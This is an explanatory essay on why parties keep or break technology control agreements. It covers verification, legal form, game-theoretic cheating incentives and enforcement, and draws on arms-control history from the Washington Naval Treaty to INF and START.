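# Verification, binding rules and unequal power in technology control agreements

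## What control agreements promise and why parties break them

A technology control agreement limits the development, possession, transfer or use of a technology. Most of the agreements with a record long enough to study concern weapons: warships in the 1920s, nuclear tests in the 1960s, and since then missiles, poison gas, germs and land mines. Some have kept their parties for decades. Others collapsed, or stayed in force on paper while one party secretly violated them. Scholars of law and of strategy disagree about why, and much of their disagreement is over how much verification, legal obligation, punishment and the parties' relative strength matter.

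Legal force and verification do not always go together. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, is legally binding, meaning that it creates an obligation under law. It has 189 parties, according to the *Biological Weapons Convention* page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). It has no inspectors, and diplomats were still discussing verification at its fiftieth anniversary (UNODA, *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50*, 2026). The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers was a political commitment, a promise made publicly or in writing that creates no legal obligation. Iran accepted a long-term presence of inspectors and 25 years of monitoring of its uranium ore concentrate, which the text, the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), describes as "voluntary measures". *Governing dual-use technologies*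 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme despite the convention until defectors exposed it, and how the United States left the Iran deal in 2018.

### Kinds of agreement and their working parts

One way to sort control agreements is by the point in a technology's life at which they bite. That is the approach of CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from a Washington think tank, the Center for a New American Security. Adding agreements among sellers gives five types:

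- Non-proliferation agreements keep a technology from reaching new holders. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, while five states that already had them keep theirs.
- Numerical limits let the parties keep a weapon and cap the quantity. New START, between the United States and Russia, capped long-range nuclear warheads and the missiles and bombers that carry them until it expired in 2026.
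- Bans forbid the parties to make or hold a weapon, though the underlying science stays open to everyone. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel land mines is a ban.
- Restrictions on use leave states free to own the weapon. The 1925 Geneva Protocol outlawed using gas and germs in war and left production alone.
- Supplier export controls are promises among sellers, and the buyers have no say. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime restrict exports of certain classes of missile, without any treaty.

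An agreement can have up to four parts: a rule, verification, enforcement and an exit clause. Verification means collecting evidence of what a party does and using it to judge whether the party is complying. The evidence can come from national technical means, which are the satellites, sensors and intelligence a state uses to monitor another state without entering it, or from on-site inspection, by people whom the inspected party admits to its facilities. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, used both. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites, and at certain sites foreign inspectors kept watch around the clock and examined every vehicle big enough to hide a treaty-limited item. For civilian nuclear programmes, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards, a system of accounting, seals, cameras and inspections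 for nuclear material. Access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets useful in a conflict, a problem researchers call the transparency–security trade-off.

Enforcement is any penalty that others impose on a violator, from withdrawn cooperation to sanctions or force. Verification and enforcement are often handled by different bodies. IAEA inspectors report to the agency's board, the board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, and the Council decides on sanctions or military action. The exit clause sets out how a party may lawfully leave. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, a state may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, and it does not need anyone else to agree.

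### What makes a rule legally binding

Lawyers generally use the definition in the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), under which a treaty is a written agreement between states that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". The Convention was drawn up in 1969 and has been in force since 1980. Under its definition, a "protocol" or an "exchange of notes" can be a treaty, and a declaration with a grand title may not be.

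A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, which matters for any technology that a state could build after refusing to join. A state can consent by signature alone if the negotiators agreed on that, but many treaties require ratification, a separate act by which the state confirms internationally that it accepts the treaty as binding. A state that has signed but not yet ratified must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Once the treaty is in force, article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the parties to perform it in good faith, and article 27 bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so.

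National law adds its own categories. In American practice, a "treaty" needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, but presidents can also make executive agreements, which are legal instruments, and political commitments, which are not (Congressional Research Service, *Withdrawal from International Agreements*, 2017). The Iran deal was a political commitment. The State Department said so in a letter to a congressman, adding that the deal's success would depend on verification and on Iran's knowing that Washington could re-impose sanctions (quoted in Weybrecht, *State Department Affirms That Iran Deal Is Only a Political Commitment*, 2015).

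Article 60 of the Vienna Convention sets out how parties may respond to a material breach of a treaty, which is either a repudiation that the convention does not permit or the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. If there are only two parties, the injured one may suspend or terminate the treaty. If there are more, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, and a party that the breach specially affects may suspend its own obligations towards the violator. In treaties in which one party's breach radically changes everyone's position, any innocent party may suspend the treaty for itself. Disarmament treaties are the standard example. The article releases injured states from their obligations but provides for no fine or sanction on the violator.

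The convention also makes a treaty void if a state obtained it by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter (article 52). The article covers only unlawful force, so it does not apply to economic pressure. A separate article preserves obligations that measures under the Charter impose on an aggressor. The convention does not apply to treaties made before it came into force, such as the one the victors imposed on Germany in 1919.

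Under the convention, a party may leave a treaty as its exit clause provides, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a party normally cannot leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to do so, in which case the departing party must give twelve months' notice. If two states disagree about whether a breach justified suspending the treaty, the convention's default procedure ends in a conciliation commission, whose report binds neither of them, rather than in a court ruling.

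### The temptation to cheat

Suppose two rival states agree not to build a certain missile, and each can then comply or cheat. The standard model of their position is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed games of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was interested in game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. The customary points appear in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In each cell, A's payoff comes first:

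| | B complies | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by complying and 1 by cheating. A does better by cheating in both cases. B faces the same payoffs, so both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by complying. The argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, and the specific numbers are a convention.

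Those numbers reflect two motives for cheating. Ambition, the wish to have the missile when the rival does not, accounts for the move from 3 to 5. Self-protection accounts for the move from 0 to 1, and it applies even to a government with no interest in an advantage, as long as it expects the other side to cheat. A false suspicion can therefore wreck an agreement about as effectively as a real violation can, and evidence that the rival is complying has value apart from catching violators.

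A cheater does not keep the payoff of 5 forever. A breakout is a dash past the agreed limit to gain an advantage before others can respond, and the response window is the time the other parties have to act before it succeeds. If the window is long enough, the others rearm and the cheater's payoff drops from 5 to 1. Suspension under article 60 works the same way, raising the injured party's payoff from 0 to 1 and lowering the cheater's to 1. If the two states face the choice again every year, cheating gains 2 points once (5 instead of 3) and then loses 2 points (1 instead of 3) in each year that the rival stays armed. A government that cares about later years therefore has a reason to comply, provided the rival notices and responds.

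A state gains little from being the only one to cheat when the weapon is nearly useless. Lamberth and Scharre conclude in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons "that are not especially valuable". They compare chemical weapons, which most states have given up, with far more destructive nuclear weapons, which the states that have them keep.

Some violations are also not deliberate cheating. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes argued in the early 1990s that most non-compliance comes from vague treaty language, states' limited capacity to carry out their promises, or social and economic changes beyond their control. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that this happens but doubt that it explains the serious cases. Their main example is the Washington Naval Treaty, the 1922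 agreement that limited the great powers' warships. It left "naval base" and "fortification" undefined, which made it unclear what Japan could build on the Pacific islands it governed. But vague wording is unlikely to explain why some ships exceeded their permitted or announced size. The treaty let states convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, and the American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came out closer to 36,000. Japan's cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by a fifth.

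### Compliance and effectiveness

Governments keep most of their treaties most of the time, usually without having to be punished. How much this achieves depends on what the treaties required. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, defines compliance as conformity between behaviour and a legal rule, and effectiveness as the degree to which the rule induces the desired change in behaviour. Either can occur without the other. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch anyway. The quotas therefore had little effect, even though recorded compliance was nearly perfect (evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures). Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could comply easily because they had no plan to build a bomb. After 1991,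 economic collapse brought the former Soviet states into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties without any effort on their part.

Whether a state complies with a treaty does not show how much the treaty changed its behaviour. If a state that would have built 100 missiles accepts a limit of 50 and builds 60, it has violated the treaty, but the treaty has still prevented 40 missiles. A neighbour that accepts a limit of 100 and builds the 100 it had planned complies fully, but the limit has not changed what it built.

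Downs and colleagues make the same point with school orchestras. A school board member who wants to cut rehearsals counts wrong notes at concerts in two districts, finds equally few in the district that rehearses less, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestras chose easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. Compliance figures lack a measure of difficulty, so Downs and colleagues propose "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

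What the parties would have done without an agreement cannot be observed directly. The paper suggests estimating it from their position at signing or from the earlier trend, and acknowledges that either estimate is crude. The 1972 SALT interim agreement froze the number of American and Soviet land-based long-range missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent. START I was much deeper on its face, cutting delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent, but the paper is cautious about this case because the Soviet state whose plans would supply the baseline had ceased to exist. Durability is how long an agreement both keeps its parties and constrains them, since one that never constrained anybody can keep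 its parties for a very long time.

### Three ways to be unequal

The two states in the table had identical payoffs, but real parties rarely do. Their payoffs come closest to equal at parity, when the parties are roughly equal in the capability that the agreement limits. Most agreements depart from parity in at least one of three ways.

An agreement's terms are unequal when its text gives some parties more than others. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five members keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to the rest, and 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to states with advanced nuclear technology.

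The text of an agreement does not show that some parties can leave more easily than others. The exit clause of the Biological Weapons Convention is the same for all its parties, but using it would harm some of them much more than others. When the United States left the Iran deal, it re-imposed its sanctions, while Iran, according to the IAEA, at first kept complying and cut back only as the sanctions tightened. A dominant party is a state or company that is strong enough to set terms for others, or that would lose less than they would by doing without the agreement. Its payoffs may not form a prisoner's dilemma. If it expects to win an arms race, it may value the race at more than the payoff of 3 it would get from mutual restraint, and then the others have to offer it something else or accept terms that favour it.

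States are unequal in their ability to punish a breach. Chayes and Chayes observed that only major powers can impose sanctions on their own, and that sanctions work best against states that are economically vulnerable and politically weak. The Biological Weapons Convention binds all its parties to the same prohibition, but complaints of a breach go to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally.

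An imposed agreement, which the weaker party accepts under threat or after defeat, tends to be unequal in all these respects. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles cut Germany's army, gave Germany no lawful way to withdraw, and left enforcement to the victors.

### Four explanations

There are four main accounts of why parties keep or break control agreements. Downs and colleagues belong to a tradition which holds that states comply when they expect others to detect and punish cheating. Chayes and Chayes put more weight on legal obligation and the consultation and argument that go with it. Lamberth and Scharre think that legal status matters little and that restraint lasts while each side fears the other will respond in kind. In the fourth account, the strongest party sets the terms, keeps them while they suit it, and leaves when they don't. All four can explain why states gave up a weapon that nobody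 much wanted, so they have to be tested on agreements where a state would have gained a real advantage by being the only one to cheat.

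## The case that detection and punishment keep agreements

The enforcement view holds that parties keep an agreement when they expect cheating to leave them worse off. Its usual starting point is "After Detection—What?", an article the strategist Fred Iklé published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. American officials were then debating how to detect secret nuclear tests, and Iklé asked what they would do once they had detected one. Good sensors alone cannot make a government expect to lose by cheating. Iklé thought a government would still cheat if it believed it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction" (quoted in Roberts 2001, *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*).

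Iklé had already sorted the possible reactions to a violation in a study for RAND, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960). World opinion might turn against the cheater. The injured country might respond politically, take military steps to restore the position that would have existed without the agreement, or go further. He expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. Economic and political sanctions might restrain a cautious government, but he doubted they would stop an adventurous one, and the injured country might drop them to protect policies it cared about more.

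Restoring the military position has a weakness as a threat, because a cheater gains if it escapes detection and, if caught, is only back where it would have been with no agreement. Iklé summed up this bet as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He concluded that the injured side had to be visibly ready for a "double sacrifice" of spending more on defence and accepting the risk of a faster arms race. Roberts reads him as pessimistic about the chances of such readiness during the Cold War.

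### The odds a cheater faces

The payoffs from the two-state missile example show how likely punishment has to be. Mutual compliance is worth 3 to each state, cheating alone is worth 5, and an arms race is worth 1. Suppose that the other state complies and that, with probability p, it catches a cheater and rearms in time, so that the cheater falls back to 1. Cheating then pays 5 with probability 1 − p and 1 with probability p, an average of 5 − 4p. Complying pays 3, so the state complies if

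5 − 4p ≤ 3, which means p ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The top of the fraction is what a successful cheater gains over complying, and the bottom is the difference between getting away with it and getting punished. Changing the payoffs moves the threshold:

| Case | Complying | Cheating, unpunished | Cheating, punished | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 3 | 5 | 1 | 50% |
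| Bigger prize | 3 | 9 | 1 | 75% |
| Harsher punishment | 3 | 5 | −1 | 33% |
| Agreement worth nothing extra to the cheater | 1 | 5 | 1 | 100% |

The last row is the clearest case of Iklé's worry. A state that signed only for cover, and values mutual restraint no more than an arms race, loses nothing when the others rearm. The threat of restoration does work on a state that values the agreement at 3, because it would lose 2 points.

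The probability in the table is the chance of punishment, which is lower than the chance of detection if the others sometimes fail to act. Suppose they detect 60 per cent of violations but respond to only half of those they detect. The cheater then faces a 30 per cent chance of punishment, and cheating is worth 5 − 4 × 0.3 = 3.8, more than the 3 from complying. Even perfect detection would raise the chance of punishment only to 50 per cent, which would leave the cheater indifferent between cheating and complying. Beyond a certain point, better monitoring cannot make up for a government's failure to act on the violations it detects.

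*Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989) bases its framework for short-notice inspections on the same two quantities, the probability of detection and the value of evasion to the evader, and neither is easy to measure. These thresholds depend on the size of the payoffs as well as their order, and nobody knows what a hidden missile is worth to a foreign government. *The politics of verification*, Allan Krass's 1985 chapter for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, calls game models "hopelessly inadequate" for real verification problems. It notes that some analysts demand a 90 per cent chance of detecting a secret nuclear test, while others think 30 per cent would deter a cheater. The table shows how they could both be right about different cheaters, but not which kind of cheater a given treaty faces.

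### Time to respond

Detection deters a breakout only if it comes before the breakout succeeds. Suppose inspectors have a 30 per cent chance each year of finding a hidden programme, regardless of what happened in earlier years. If the cheater needs only one year, the chance of finding the programme in time is 30 per cent, which is below the one-half threshold. If the cheater needs two years, the chance is 1 − 0.7², or 51 per cent, and over three years it is 66 per cent. The same inspectors can therefore deter a slow programme but fail to deter a fast one. If the other parties also need a year to rearm, a discovery in the final year is too late, and the chance of finding a three-year programme in time falls to 51 per cent.

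Supporters of SALT II, the 1979 treaty on American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, argued that missile programmes were slow enough for cheating to be detected. The Mershon Center's *SALT II* (1979), a paper that Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University prepared for a mock Senate hearing, divides a new weapon's life into research, development, testing, production and deployment. Milburn and Watman wrote that the whole process took at least ten years and that the United States could watch every stage except research. If it had only a 50 per cent chance of noticing a programme at each of the other four stages, the chance of missing it at all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6 per cent.

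That multiplication assumes that the four chances are independent, but a state that has learned to fool satellites at one stage may well fool them at the next. Milburn and Watman answered that radar, infrared sensors and cameras each cover weaknesses in the others. A state that built more of an existing missile could also skip development and most testing. If the odds of detection were still even at production and at deployment, its chance of escaping both times would be one in four, though Milburn and Watman thought these two stages especially hard to hide.

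Analysts also need time to work out what they have seen. According to *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a treaty critique preserved in CIA files, the United States took more than two years to determine the characteristics of one Soviet missile, the SS-19, with confidence. That was before the Soviet Union began encrypting its test data on a large scale and before the United States lost its listening posts in Iran.

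### How much verification is enough

American governments tried to turn these considerations into a standard. Under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, a treaty was "adequately" verifiable if the United States would detect any cheating that posed a significant military risk, or affected the strategic balance, in time to respond effectively. Such violations were called militarily significant. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, told senators that this left the Soviet Union in a "double bind", because cheating small enough to hide would not be worth the political risk, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time. Even a modest chance of getting caught deters a small violation because there is little to gain from it, while the larger gain from a major violation comes with a high risk.

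Negotiators could set the limit high enough that any strategically significant violation would be detected. Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* reports that the Nixon administration spent 1969 and 1970 looking for the lowest level of forces above which such a violation could not be hidden. This reasoning also implies that deeper cuts need closer inspection, as Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961. Ten hidden warheads matter much more when each side is allowed 50 than when each is allowed 5,000.

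But people disagreed about what was significant. One proposal to stop the production of nuclear explosives was considered adequately verifiable if monitors could detect secret production equal to a tenth of the American stockpile over ten years. SIPRI calculates that a cheater who stayed just under that limit could make material for at least 1,000 weapons a year. Brown thought a president who defended such a standard would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

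Critics wanted a stricter standard than adequate verification. Some held that small violations mattered because they showed whether the Soviet Union could be trusted, or because Moscow was using them to test American resolve. Others assumed that the Soviet Union was cheating and asked for proof that it wasn't, which no monitoring system can supply. One senator told Brown that his wife would be suspicious if he came home and said he had been "adequately faithful". Brown replied that it would depend on the alternative, which in arms control was no agreement.

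The Reagan administration replaced the standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, describes this as a stricter test that emphasized on-site inspection. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), specialists avoided the word "verifiability" because it implied a certainty nobody could reach, and spoke instead of five levels of confidence, from high to very low.

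In practice the new standard was close to the old one. In a December 1987 speech about the INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of intermediate range, Reagan's arms control adviser Paul Nitze said that effective verification meant detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. (The text is in the file of the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).) He admitted that the Soviet Union might hide a missile, but said it could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain their bases without the United States noticing, and that without those things the missiles would not be a significant force. Inspection had increased, however, and under the INF Treaty it included counting missiles on site, watching their destruction and monitoring a factory.

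### Why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement

Iklé was writing about a test ban that did not yet exist. By the 1990s there were hundreds of agreements to study, and "managerial" scholars such as the Chayeses concluded from the good record of compliance that enforcement mattered little. Downs and colleagues agreed that compliance was good, but argued that this was because states mostly choose treaties that ask little of them. Such treaties offer little reward for cheating, so parties keep them with hardly any enforcement. This record is therefore not evidence that states would keep a demanding treaty with equally little enforcement.

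They support this with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and sign a treaty to cut tariffs equally. Both gain from a deeper cut, but the temptation to cheat while the other side complies grows faster than the gain. The treaty is held together by the threat that both countries will return to high tariffs for a time, and deeper cuts require a longer punishment. With an interest rate of 5 per cent per period, a 5 per cent cut needs a punishment of two periods. If any violation ended cooperation for good, the treaty could sustain a cut of at most about 37 per cent. These figures are specific to the model, but they show how the available punishment can limit what states can agree to.

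The punishment has to leave the cheater no better off than if it had complied. It does not have to be proportionate or fair, and no world court has to impose it. Downs and colleagues expect most effective enforcement to be decentralised, through retaliation by individual states or pressure on another issue the cheater cares about.

If enforcement did not matter, we would expect to see many demanding treaties without it. The paper found few in arms control. It concedes that there is "no easy answer" to three exceptions, the INF Treaty, the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe and START I, which required a good deal but had no enforcement provisions to match. The paper doubts that Soviet plans are a sound baseline for judging how demanding these treaties were, but that doubt is weakest for the INF Treaty, which the Soviet Union signed four years before it dissolved.

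Trade fits the theory better. Under the GATT, the earlier world trade agreement, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and the members authorised retaliation only once. In the 1990s, governments agreed to much deeper commitments and created the World Trade Organization, which set deadlines for disputes and authorised retaliation automatically unless every member objected. Downs and colleagues believe that governments would not have accepted the deeper terms without this enforcement. The organisation was only a year old when they wrote, which was too early to tell whether the new system worked, so the case shows only what negotiators thought they needed.

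Their most detailed case is oil pollution from tankers. From 1954, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but the rules had little success until 1978, and discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. A new convention then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. These cost money and took up cargo space, yet compliance became almost perfect. Port authorities could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000, far more than the usual fine. But the new rule also made violations much easier to find, since inspectors can check a ship's tanks in port but cannot easily watch what it discharges in mid-ocean. The case therefore supports detection and punishment together, but doesn't show how much each contributed.

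Compliance with the rules of eleven international fisheries commissions was also poor until countries gained control of waters up to 200 miles from their coasts and could police them. The Mediterranean Plan against pollution dropped any meaningful restriction on dumping and had no means of enforcing what was left, and pollution rose. Downs and colleagues also cite two 1994 studies that found the Montreal Protocol, the agreement to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, mostly required cuts that producers were already willing to make.

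The cases are counterexamples to the claim that enforcement is marginal. The paper says they are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often enforcement decides the outcome. It also concedes that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. It still defends enforcement because governments have a better idea of how to use it deliberately than how to use those other influences.

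### Objections and replies

Punishing a cheater can hurt the country doing the punishing. When the United States concluded that Russia had violated the INF Treaty, one possible response was to leave other arms control agreements too. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* reports that several analysts warned this would lift all limits on Russia's nuclear forces. In a treaty with many members, retaliating by breaking the same rule also harms the members that have kept it. States that a violation does not threaten have little reason to act. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and East Asian governments took little interest in Iraq's.

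The objection is weakest when there are two rivals and the violation is dangerous. In the missile example, the injured state punishes the violation by rearming, which leaves it better off. Where punishing would hurt the state that does it, Downs and colleagues reply that governments' reluctance to punish helps explain why so many treaties are shallow, but does not show that deep treaties could work without punishment. They think trade ministers often want weak penalties that prevent constant cheating but still let them give in to a powerful industry occasionally. One remedy might be to admit only states that will seldom need to cheat, which would make a treaty deeper but leave it with fewer members, though they say they do not know whether states really face that choice.

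Another objection is that the evidence is seldom clear enough to act on. The SALT II treaty allowed each side's new missiles to grow by 5 per cent in volume, although American estimates of the size of existing Soviet missiles were reportedly uncertain by about 10 per cent. It also let both sides encrypt the data that missiles transmit in flight tests, except where this impeded verification. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* attributes one of the most serious compliance disputes of the period to that poorly defined exception. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxins known as "yellow rain" in Asia. It failed to persuade many friendly governments, and Roberts thinks the episode damaged American credibility for years afterwards. Prior beliefs strongly affect how people interpret such evidence. In a statistical example described by SIPRI, a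 satellite counts launchers in a random sample of shelters, and the same count can confirm one observer's belief that the other side is complying and another's that it is cheating.

Ambiguity makes agreements harder to enforce even when nobody cheats. Suppose a compliant state is punished by mistake with probability f. Complying is then worth 3 − 2f, and the chance of punishing a real cheater must be at least (1 + f)/2 to deter cheating. If one compliant state in five is wrongly punished, the threshold rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Milburn and Watman replied that governments do not need courtroom proof. Governments can raise a suspicion privately and treat the answer as further evidence, because a state with nothing to hide can usually explain itself. This works between two governments that talk regularly, but it helps less in persuading allies to impose sanctions, for which Iklé thought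 the evidence had to look "authoritative and impartial" to the public.

Managerial scholars say many violations are unintended, which would make punishing them pointless. Downs and colleagues dispute this with examples from trade and fishing as well as warships. Few governments claimed to be confused about whether European subsidies for wheat flour and pasta broke the trade rules. Rich countries whose fleets overfished could have paid for monitoring if they had wanted to. Still, punishing an honest mistake has the same effect as a false alarm, so a party that relies on enforcement must be able to tell mistakes from cheating before it retaliates.

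The Chayeses argued that the risk of exposure can deter violations even without sanctions, because a violation brings less benefit if others are likely to discover it. That holds only if the others act on what they discover. According to the historian Robert Kaufman, cited by Downs and colleagues, the United States missed most Japanese violations of the Washington Naval Treaty between the wars, and domestic politics stopped it from responding effectively to those it knew about or suspected.

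The detection condition rules out agreements where the gain from cheating is large and punishment is slow or unlikely. It still allows agreements between rivals who would each gain by cheating alone but expect to be caught in time, so it does not support the conclusion some sceptics draw from this record, that arms control between enemies is hopeless. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) describes a century of American idealism that produced "predictably disadvantageous" results for the United States. Roberts notes that opponents of arms control have long cited Iklé for the idea that it is possible only when it is unnecessary, though Iklé himself later ran the US government's Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

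## The case for binding law and the case for informal restraint

In the enforcement view, states keep control agreements because they expect retaliation if they break them, and a state can retaliate over a broken promise whether or not the promise was legally binding. Many lawyers and diplomats think legal form matters much more than this view implies. Others think that a treaty mostly adds delay, and that rivals can restrain each other just as well through letters, declarations or unspoken understandings.

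Legal force comes in degrees. In *The Concept of Legalization* (2000; reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations*, 2006), Kenneth Abbott, Robert Keohane and colleagues measure it by obligation (whether a rule is legally binding), precision (whether it defines the required conduct unambiguously) and delegation (whether a third party may interpret and apply it). Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, call an arrangement hard law if it is strong on all three, and soft law if it is weaker on one or more.

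An agreement can be strong on one dimension and weak on another. The North Atlantic Treaty is binding, but its article on military preparation is imprecise because it commits members to "maintain and develop" their capacity to resist attack without setting any amount. The Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 East–West accord on security and human rights, has sixty pages of detailed provisions but is not a treaty. Abbott and Snidal think states often do better with soft law, because it is easier to agree on, requires them to give up less sovereignty and leaves room to adjust when the future is uncertain.

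### Violations without cheating

The best-known defence of treaties as law, *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes 1993), plays down punishment. Chayes and Chayes assume that states tend to keep their treaties. They admit that statistics cannot confirm either this assumption or its rival, that states break treaties whenever doing so serves their interests. For example, there is no clear way to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They prefer their own assumption because it draws attention to the remedies that governments use every day. They also cite a survey in which Robert Keohane found only forty "theoretically interesting" cases, in two centuries of American foreign relations, where an inconvenient commitment raised a serious question of whether to comply. Such cases are rare, but limits on valuable weapons are likely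 to be among them.

Chayes and Chayes blame most violations on ambiguity, lack of capacity and delay. Their main example of ambiguity is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. It required early-warning radars to stand "along the periphery" of the country and face outward. The Soviet Union put some radars as far as 400 kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this encouraged Moscow to build another at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Soviet territory.

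Lack of capacity is clearest in environmental treaties. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging chemicals, only about half its members had fully reported their consumption, and most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Delay also matters because some obligations take years to carry out. START I, for example, gave its parties seven years to make their cuts, so both sides would still have been far above the final limits in the second year.

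Parties can address these causes of noncompliance by settling disputes over wording, paying for technical help and pressing a suspected violator to explain itself until it runs out of excuses. Over several years the United States pressed Moscow about the Krasnoyarsk radar, sometimes at the highest levels. The Soviet government maintained that it tracked objects in space, but eventually acknowledged that the radar breached the ABM Treaty and agreed to eliminate it. The treaty stayed in force throughout. But the United States had tied progress on future arms agreements to the dispute, so enforcement theorists could also cite the case.

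Chayes and Chayes think a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance. For example, American police tolerate drivers who go about ten miles an hour over the limit, and the Reagan administration reported a long list of Soviet violations without seriously trying to leave the treaties. They accept that security treaties call for stricter standards because the stakes are higher. Their explanation of noncompliance fits weapons less well than pollution because, as they note, any state, however poor, can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere. Ambiguity is therefore the excuse most likely to matter in arms control, at least until a state has to destroy weapons it already has.

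### How legal force could change behaviour

Defenders of binding agreements need to explain how a legal duty changes a government's behavior when no court can enforce it. It might do so in at least six ways, each of which has limits.

Ratification can filter out governments that don't mean what they sign. In *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), also in the Simmons and Steinberg collection, the political scientist Charles Lipson notes that a ratification debate reveals how deep national support goes. It also brings together the officials, legislators and private groups who will later sustain the agreement. But the payoffs in the missile example show that this filter can fail. Each side gets 1 point from an arms race, and the agreement raises that to 3 for an honest state and 5 for an undetected cheat. If ratification took 3 points from every government, the honest state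 would stay out and the cheat would join. To work as a filter, ratification has to be harder for insincere governments, as it might be where legislators can question the officials who would run a secret programme. In a dictatorship it may take almost no effort. Chayes and Chayes concede that some states joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of keeping them.

Domestic law can extend a treaty to people who never signed it. A government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide emissions has to pass and enforce laws that control power stations and drivers. In the United States and many other countries, a treaty becomes part of the law of the land. But domestic controls can fail. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control exports were presumably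 strongest. Governments can also pass such laws without a treaty requiring them. Nuclear suppliers, for example, coordinated their export rules through a side-agreement and applied them through national regulations.

Precise wording leaves states fewer excuses for breaking a rule. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is two or three pages long. START I is the size of a telephone book because American negotiators wanted to leave less room for interpretation. But detail can also create loopholes. Lamberth and Scharre recount that before the First World War, states outlawed poison gas only when it came from projectiles. At the Second Battle of Ypres, Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the rule technically allowed.

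**Official routines** can make compliance the default. Governments can't reweigh every commitment each day, so officials usually follow the existing rule, and anyone who proposes an open violation must make a strong case for it. An office set up to carry out a treaty also depends on it for jobs and funding. When the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, Congress insisted on the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty, which barred tests of missile-defence "components". The Pentagon set up a legal unit to review every proposed test against detailed internal rules. The unit applied the rules conscientiously, but they were secret, and it often approved tests because of design limits that an outsider could not necessarily see. Chayes and Chayes doubt that Washington would have accepted Soviet tests on the same terms.

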